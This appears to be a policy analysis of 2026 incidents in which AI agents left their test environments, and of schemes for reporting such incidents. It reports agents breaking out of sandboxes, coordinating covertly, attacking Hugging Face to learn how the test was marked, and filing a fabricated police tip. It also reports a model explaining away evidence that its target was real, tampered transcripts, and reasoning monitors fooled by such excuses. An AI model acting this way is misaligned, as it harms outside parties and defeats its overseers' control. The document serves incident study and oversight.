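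According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had already noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling that incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. The warning stayed inside the company, as it had at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island.

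AISI was the quickest to find its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated networks, in which seven models made 122 attempts at a hacking challenge. In 10 of those attempts, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. On 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, a general security monitor that was not designed to watch evaluations flagged data leaving one of the test systems. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a volunteer maintainer rejected it.

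Anthropic found its incidents by reading old records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that neither of the two affected organisations the company had managed to reach had noticed anything. One of the models had published harmful software on a public website. The website's security system removed the software after about an hour, which limited the damage but did not lead anyone to Anthropic.

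The false police tip shows that an incident can go unnoticed by its victim. Anthropic had sent a model to random websites to complete tasks, and one of the sites was a Philadelphia police page about a real unsolved murder. The model submitted an invented eyewitness account. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the tip entered police records, but the email announcing it went to a spam folder. The email stayed there for 72 days before Anthropic found the tip in its test logs.

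After an incident is noticed, the victim and the developer may each hold only part of the evidence. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model was researching Australian healthcare costs when it reached parts of a public statistics portal that the government says were closed. OpenAI said that the model had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking. Both sides said there was no evidence that it had read any patient's records. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that Albanese also criticised OpenAI's response. The 84-day delay in notifying Australia makes such disputes harder to settle, because the portal's logs may no longer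 be complete.

### One disclosure set off another search

Anthropic began its review on 23 July because OpenAI had published a short public statement two days earlier. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, checked 141,006 test runs, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. The earliest dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months before looking for it. This is perhaps the best evidence from 2026 that sharing incidents works, since Anthropic learned what to look for from a statement with almost no technical detail.

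If OpenAI had told other developers in late May that its agents were reaching the internet, Anthropic might have searched its records two months sooner. But OpenAI had not grasped the importance of what its team had seen, and developers can't report a problem they haven't recognised. A reporting scheme that covered unexplained behaviour as well as incidents would have been more likely to produce a warning.

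Anthropic reported on 9 September that its first search had been incomplete because the AI agent it relied on to find the relevant transcripts had missed a group of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these tests in August while collecting records for METR, and found the January incident among them. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It filtered them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that were flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

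Less than three weeks later, Anthropic found the false police tip. This is consistent with the September result, because Anthropic considers the tip and the visa forms much less severe than the four intrusions. But it shows how much the result of a search depends on the severity threshold. Someone affected by a less severe incident, such as a detective investigating a false tip, would probably want a lower threshold.

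The visa forms also show that developers may not apply a lesson from one kind of test to others. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents turned to the State Department's real website after practice versions failed to load. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), 19 of the 20 forms date from August, and officials had processed none of them when the problem came to light. Anthropic was already tightening its cybersecurity tests by August, and its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the changes at the end of that month. Anthropic either did not extend those changes to tests involving ordinary websites or did not do so in time.

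### First accounts and later corrections

Companies that disclose quickly will get some things wrong. On 21 July OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack partly to a "pre-release model", which sounded like a product. A week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and added that agents had used four accounts on other services. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not a failure of public reporting as long as the company dates them and makes them openly.

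In September Anthropic made a more important correction, withdrawing its July judgement that its three incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and their written reasoning described the systems they attacked as part of a simulation. Anthropic's researchers had since restarted one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. The model hardly changed its behaviour when they made it clearer that the target was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and says it should not have relied so heavily on the model's account of its beliefs.

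The July report was still worth publishing because its dates and list of affected systems, which other developers needed first, remain useful. Explaining the cause took another six weeks and a series of experiments. A reporting form that requires a root cause within days would therefore tend to collect wrong answers, unless it also required a later update.

Developers who wait for a full explanation leave others without details in the meantime. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI, which promised a technical report but gave no date. Hugging Face had published its own technical post-mortem by 29 July, according to a later Fortune (2026) story. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, 36 days after its first statement.

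Anthropic's October report on the visa forms and similar cases, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), does not name the affected organisations. Anthropic withheld the names partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail for the same reason. Journalists identified the police force almost immediately, and The Jakarta Post's *Anthropic discloses fake tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) named Philadelphia the next day. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that the White House had by then begun to require such disclosures.

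### The same contractor and the same kind of broken task

All four of Anthropic's intrusions happened in tests built by Irregular, a testing contractor. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew this until July, although the fault had contributed to an incident in January.

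Dubach notes that OpenAI's updates also mentioned incidents involving Irregular and AISI, which OpenAI described as separate from the Hugging Face attack. Two developers' public accounts therefore referred to the same contractor, but in different documents, so readers had to make the connection themselves.

A contractor's mistake looks like an isolated oddity in each customer's records. Suppose four developers use the same faulty test environment, and each has a 20% chance of noticing the fault in any given month, independently of the others. A developer working alone has a 20% chance of knowing about it by the end of the month. If all four share what they find, the chance that they know is:

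1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%

For this to work, the shared report has to identify who built the environment, what access the agent was supposed to have, and what access it had. These details are much less embarrassing than a break-in, so companies might agree to share them even if they refused to share transcripts. A contractor could also warn its other customers directly, but only once it learns of the fault, and Anthropic did not tell Irregular until 27 July.

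Comparing the incidents reveals a second shared factor that no single report could have established. In several of them, the agent had a task it could not complete in the intended way. In the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

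(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

AISI found that faulty instructions had led some of its agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. Two of Anthropic's three July incidents began when a model could not reach its fictional target, and the visa form incident happened after the practice websites failed. Broken tasks explain only part of the misbehavior, because AISI's agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed, but they are easy to fix. A developer who had seen all of these cases together in July could have started by checking which of its own tests were impossible.

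The evaluators have separately drawn similar conclusions. AISI now checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route, requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and is building monitors that can block an agent during a test. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. It has also added a deliberately broken task to its own tests to see whether a new model follows the rules when it cannot succeed.

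### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outsiders to study its incident while its own investigation was under way. Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

The investigators' visit to OpenAI was originally planned for two days, from 29 to 31 July. After they questioned how OpenAI had compiled the data, the company invited them back for 5 and 6 August. When they noted in their second draft that the records were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set for a third visit on 15 and 16 August. By the end, they had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 full transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

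These records changed the account of the incident. OpenAI had said in July that its models were trying to obtain the answers to a test. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most already had a way to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be marked, because they wrongly believed that the marking program would also check how they had got each answer. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have removed the main motive for the attack.

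The terms of the inquiry limited what it could establish:

| Term | Effect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July | Excluded the signs seen in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems |
| OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were out of scope | Nobody outside judged why the company had missed the warnings, or whether its remedies would work |
| OpenAI could remove any non-public information, apart from the general terms of the inquiry | The public report has at most 30 direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private one had over 100 |
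| METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits | OpenAI did not pay for a verdict, but the work depended on its help |
| The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication | They could not confirm or dispute its claims |

The first two restrictions are the most serious for studying detection. Only OpenAI has given an account of why its staff failed to connect the events of May and early July. The investigators had no mandate to test that account in the way the NTSB tested the FAA's account after the crash of Flight 514.

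The investigators also had far more text than three people could read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. Such errors can distort a count. Suppose, as an invented example, that 65 of 1,300 transcripts (5%) show a certain behaviour. An AI reader that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will report 52 + 62 = 114 cases, nearly twice the true number. People can correct the figure by reading a random sample of the transcripts, including some that the AI reader did not flag. The agents that produced the transcripts had also tried to alter them, and succeeded in about 7% of those examined, though only in small ways.

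Critics wanted more than this arrangement could give. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) highlighted, on the day of publication, what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed. The commenter who called for investigators to have the NTSB's powers objected to the same weakness, since a company that writes the terms can leave out the questions it least wants answered.

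The investigators acknowledge part of this, writing that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders next time. These considerations affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their conclusions, and they praise the company for sharing more data each time they asked.

The investigators' reply is persuasive about the findings they published. They disclosed the terms, the credits and their own mixed motives, which is more than readers usually learn about an audit. The reply doesn't answer the objection about scope, because even honest investigators can only pursue the questions they are allowed to ask. The inquiry is a good model for establishing how agents behaved, but a poor one for investigating a company's conduct.

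Anthropic's later agreement with METR is broader. It runs for an initial eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR's researchers. AISI also planned a review by METR, but AISI was still settling the scope when it published its report. METR may therefore see the internal records of three separate groups of incidents, and could look for common causes that the published accounts leave out, but any mistake in its methods would affect all three reviews.

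### Incidents that nobody has found

The published cases can't show how often AI agents act outside their tests. Anthropic's first review found 6 such runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found 10 among 122, or about 1 in 12. Most of this gap probably comes from differences between the tests. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, while Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model might have obtained it, and most of those models presumably never did.

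Even AISI's comparison of models within one experiment is doubtful. Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. Chance would be unlikely to explain that difference if the runs were independent, but one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so a single bad run could lead to several more.

Counts of incidents per developer are even less informative. Anthropic has the most rows in the table above, but it also searched 481 million transcripts and published cases it considered minor. A developer that had never searched its records would have no rows. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, so the well-known cases are a small and unrepresentative selection.

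Monitors can also miss incidents in which the agent's explanation is convincing. When Anthropic tested a new set of monitors on its known incidents, the monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Such incidents may therefore be overrepresented among those that remain hidden.

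Anthropic's large search found all four incidents the company already knew about, but this is a weak check, because a search that misses about half of all incidents could still find them all. Developers could better measure the share of incidents a search finds with a blind test like those used in drug laboratories. Someone outside the search team would hide, say, 50 realistic records of simulated incidents among the real records. If the search found 40 of them, its detection rate would be about 80%, and four real discoveries would then suggest a total of about five. The simulated records would have to resemble the incidents that people tend to miss, including those with a plausible excuse.

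## 2025 to 2026: exchanges among developers and with government

Anthropic searched its test records in July 2026 because OpenAI had published a statement about its own agents. The two companies already had a private channel for warning each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that began work in 2023. In March 2025, all members of the Forum signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced AI models. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), lists its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

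### The developers' private channel

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three kinds of information that members can share:

| Kind | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks (ways to get past a model's safeguards), corrupted training data |
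| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Likely attackers and their methods |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological weapons, hacking, autonomous action |

This scheme doesn't clearly cover an agent that escapes from a test, because "threats" means attacks on models rather than attacks by them. But the last category includes autonomy, so OpenAI could probably have shared the warning signs it saw in May 2026, though there is no public evidence that it did.

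Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use information they receive from each other only for safety and security. The Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, such as evaluating models and improving safeguards. If one member describes a prompt that defeats its filters, another can test its own models with that prompt and retrain them, but it can't use the information to win customers. The Forum says the arrangement also protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors.

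According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, such as biology questions that either a student or a terrorist might ask. In the May brief, the Forum credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms. Neither document gives the number of items shared or describes a flaw that a member fixed as a result.

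The most specific public example dates from April 2026. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. Sharing was relatively easy because each company was a victim and none had to admit a mistake.

Outsiders can check very little of this. A participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement is not public, so readers can't tell whether or how anyone enforces it. The Frontier Model Forum told a government workshop in May 2026 that it has no role in mandatory incident reporting.

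In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that legal duties should cover only precisely defined incidents, and that voluntary channels suit near misses better. It warns that large numbers of minor reports could hide the serious ones, and that companies would share less with one another if sharing triggered a duty to tell a regulator. These concerns are reasonable, but the Forum's members are the companies that a broader duty would bind. GovAI, which has no such stake, wants near-miss reporting to be mandatory.

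### SAFE, from report to lesson

On 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI's statement, about two dozen organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. A week later it had more than 120 members and had proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. The members include banks, chip makers and security companies, but SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, have contributed software to the alliance.

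Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes what members would have to report. An incident qualifies if an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it lacks permission. Members would also report certain near misses. The draft says that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that an agent's belief that it was in a simulation does not exempt the incident. Anthropic's intrusions would therefore have been reportable, but the visa forms and the false police tip might not have been, because Claude submitted them through websites that anyone can use.

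Suppose a member discovers on Thursday 1 October 2026 that its agent has entered a supplier's computers and exposed customer data. If the deadlines run from that day, the steps would be:

| Time allowed | Step | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the supplier | 1 October, if possible |
| 72 hours | Tell customers whose data may have leaked | 4 October |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report | 7 October |
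| 30 days | Publish preliminary facts, where appropriate | 31 October |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs | 30 December |

Cybersecurity Dive reports the 72-hour step and adds that security, legal or investigative constraints can limit the 30-day report. Separating the first facts from the later update is sensible, given how often OpenAI and Anthropic had to correct their early explanations. Both companies published their first accounts in July, well within 30 days of noticing the incidents, though neither belonged to SAFE. The deadlines would matter more for a company that preferred to wait, but they wouldn't help with an incident that nobody had noticed.

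Members would also have to preserve evidence. The website TinyFish (2026) counts nine categories of evidence in the draft, including prompts, records of the agent's steps, tool calls, permissions and any human approval. The list covers much of what Ezell and colleagues wanted companies to keep for investigators. TinyFish warns that the list could also determine which events the exchange recognises, since a company without these records may be unable to show what happened.

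SAFE would then examine the reports for failures that recur across members. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, published *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) as a draft for comment. The draft says the reviews would cover the whole system around an agent, including its tools, monitoring, suppliers and the people in charge. It also says SAFE could publish reusable tests, detection rules and recommended settings.

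For example, if two members reported unintended internet access like that in Irregular's tests for Anthropic, SAFE could publish a short program that tries to reach an outside website before each test and cancels the test if it connects. Other developers could run the program without knowing who had made the mistake.

Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". This limit keeps regulators from running the exchange, although a company might still speak less freely with a regulator present.

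SAFE remains a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance joined the Linux Foundation on 14 September (Linux Foundation, 2026), but that month the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. No published source shows that the exchange has since begun taking reports.

### Who would receive the reports, and who would dare to send them

Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that SAFE is modeled on NASA's aviation reporting system, and compared the software surrounding an agent to a flight recorder because the software can see everything the agent does. NASA keeps its reporting system separate from flight recordings. SAFE would combine reports with recordings, which would let analysts check a company's account against the data. The combined file would also be much more useful to anyone suing the company.

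Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who once reported himself to NASA, thinks the proposal lacks an equivalent of NASA. In his essay for CircleID, he notes that the draft includes no international public institution, although SAFE would help decide what counts as an AI incident. He compares this with the internet's address system, which the US government began handing to a private-led body in 1998. In his view, that body did not gain full international legitimacy until 2016.

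Accascina wants public bodies such as the OECD to help define the categories of incident and distribute the lessons, but he doesn't want governments to run SAFE or read confidential reports. He thinks the lessons should be public by default, because otherwise developers outside the alliance would keep repeating mistakes that its members already understood. Under his proposal, a company could correct errors but could not decide alone whether publication is safe.

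The Linux Foundation promises that no single vendor or part of the industry will control the findings, which answers some of the concern. Nuclear operators have also shown that a private body can collect frank reports, but they don't sell safety equipment to one another, whereas several members of the alliance sell security products and could profit from knowing whose defences had failed. Removing names before members see a report would help, and the draft includes this as a principle.

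The lack of immunity is harder to fix. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft as saying that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A plaintiff's lawyer could therefore demand the evidence a member preserved for SAFE. Only lawmakers can change this, and even the 2015 cyber-sharing Act doesn't block lawsuits over a breach itself.

Nvidia replies that the security industry is already used to sharing. Julien Soriano, an Nvidia security executive, told Axios there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to join. This is encouraging, but it is better evidence about the organisations that have joined than about OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have the most embarrassing reports to file.

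A reader of Accascina's essay, Justin Philip Flores, doubted that voters would accept immunity for AI companies after the summer's incidents. He also pointed out that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft go off course without a report, while outsiders can rarely see inside an AI company. His example was ROME, an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba. A cloud firewall caught its escape, and the team training it assumed it was an ordinary break-in until they matched the firewall's timestamps with their training records. They disclosed the incident as an anecdote in a much longer paper.

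Accascina answered that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists, but that doesn't explain why a company would contribute to it. A better answer may be that SAFE also invites cloud providers, toolmakers and infrastructure operators to take part. If they reported intrusions by other companies' agents, a developer that stayed silent would be more likely to be found out. Reporting would then look less risky by comparison, even without immunity.

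In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Muncaster (2026) quotes security specialist Jacob Krell, who expects near misses to be the most valuable reports. Software flaws have identifiers and patches, but when an agent tests a boundary and fails to cross it, there is nothing to patch, and usually nobody publishes the attempt. Outsiders are also least likely to see near misses, so SAFE would depend on its members' willingness to report them.

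### The federal guidance of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and it uses the term "super intelligence" for advanced AI. It defines a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it. An incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if nobody outside the company is harmed.

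A control near miss is an event that stopped short of this but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Here is how the definitions might apply to some familiar cases:

| Event | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a database after instructions to change nothing | Control incident | It broke an explicit limit, and no attacker told it to |
| A malicious email makes an office assistant leak data | Neither | The attacker directed the action |
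| OpenAI's agents reach the internet in May 2026 | Control incident, or at least a near miss | They got past a control, whether or not they harmed outsiders |
| Claude submits real visa forms | Control incident | It contacted outsiders beyond the scope of its test |
| A permission check blocks a forbidden command | Possibly a near miss | It depends on how easily the agent could have got through |

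These definitions are much broader than those in the state laws, which mostly require death, injury or a catastrophic risk. But a company that shared only control incidents would leave out cases where attackers tricked an agent. The guidance treats those cases differently because the agent followed someone's instructions, even though they were malicious.

The guidance has ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The response stage includes collecting, keeping and analysing evidence. The reporting stage has separate practices for coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

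The separation makes sense because these audiences need different things. When OpenAI's model entered the Australian statistics portal, the portal's operators needed to know the time and the addresses involved while they still had their logs. Officials in other countries might have wanted an early warning, even an incomplete one. Other developers needed to know how the agent got in, but OpenAI could safely publish that only after the vulnerability was fixed. A single report for everyone would either reach the victim too late or disclose the vulnerability to the public too early.

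Victims may also notice an intrusion first, so NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. But such a channel would not have helped Hugging Face in July, because the company didn't know whose agent had attacked it.

The agencies also want each company to set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, and they list severity scores as an area for future work. Until companies agree on a scale, their totals won't be comparable. One company might record every blocked command as a near miss, while another might record only cases where an agent reached the internet.

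NIST had begun consulting on these questions before the Hugging Face break-in. In May 2026 it held a workshop with more than 400 participants, and in November it published the results in a report, IR 8621. According to a short summary, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. Future work includes revising NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents, helping model developers prepare, and improving how organisations collect evidence and share information.

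NIST also plans to clarify how responsibilities are divided among developers, deployers and users. People harmed by an agent may not belong to any of these groups. The Philadelphia police, for example, had not deployed or used the model that sent them a false tip. A plan that assigns duties only among those three groups could leave it unclear who should inform victims or help them recover. The October guidance is better in this respect because it devotes a practice to affected parties, but companies can choose not to follow it.

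### The White House accord and task force

In September 2026, President Trump and the chief executives of AI companies signed an accord on super intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", which suggests that it creates no legal duty. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that followed, and he and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord.

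After Anthropic disclosed the visa forms, the task force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately, as Gold (2026) reported on 13 October in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force had not yet formally adopted its charter, but its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. "Rogue behaviour" is much vaguer than the definition of a control incident, so a cautious company might report nearly everything and another might report very little.

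On 15 October the task force adopted a charter that gave it until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on "model control and accountability" and other subjects. According to a White House account that Stan cites, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting.

Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is in charge of building the reporting system. It should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Companies might well use it to keep the government's goodwill. But the officials who would receive the reports have threatened companies that respond badly. They have announced no waiver of penalties like the one the FAA offered pilots in 1975.

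### Reports from developers and reports from victims

A reporting system for AI companies cannot simply copy one for the companies that AI agents attack. Suppose a developer's agent enters a power company's network during a test. Each side has different evidence and different reasons to stay silent:

| | The developer | The power company |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | Which model acted, its instructions and its written reasoning | When the intruder arrived, what it touched and what stopped working |
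| May not know | What damage the agent did | Whose agent it was, or whether a criminal had sent it |
| Fears | Liability for causing the attack | Blame for weak security |

According to EconoTimes, the legal protections that the task force was discussing in November 2026 were for infrastructure companies that report attacks on themselves. These protections would be easier to justify than immunity for developers because they would protect victims from some of the consequences of reporting an attack. They could also indirectly expose developers' failures if officials traced an attack back to a test.

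But it would give a developer no new reason to report its own agent, and it would not help with near misses inside a company, where there is no victim. Investigators would also need both reports to understand the attack. A common format for times, network addresses and agent identifiers would help them match the two, as CVE numbers do for reports of software flaws.

### How the schemes compare

| | Frontier Model Forum agreement | SAFE | Federal guidance | Task force's system |
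|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Other members | The exchange and affected organisations | Affected parties, government and the public | Federal government |
| Coverage | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Agents' intrusions, data breaches and some near misses | Control incidents and near misses | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems |
| Protection | Limits on how members use information | Confidentiality, but no immunity | Cannot grant immunity | None announced for developers |
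| Investigation | No published procedure | Joint analysis of reports | Company analyses its own evidence | None announced |
| Feedback | Private exchanges and shared resources | Recommended safeguards, tests and detection rules | Companies share information publicly | Not announced |
| Published evidence of use | General statements, without counts | None | None | None |

SAFE has the most detailed plan for learning from incident reports, but the companies behind the best-known incidents have not joined it. OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement has no published procedure for investigating incidents. The four schemes could complement one another if they used the same definitions. Currently, the same intrusion by an agent could count as a capability of concern under the first, a reportable incident under the second, a control incident under the third and rogue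 behaviour under the fourth.

Only the Forum has published evidence of use, and its statements are too general to show how well the agreement works. It could publish the number of warnings shared, how many led another member to change something, and how long those changes took, without revealing any jailbreaks. NASA publishes totals of its reports and alerts, and an inspector general has examined the government's channel for cyber threats. The Forum has not announced any comparable outside check.
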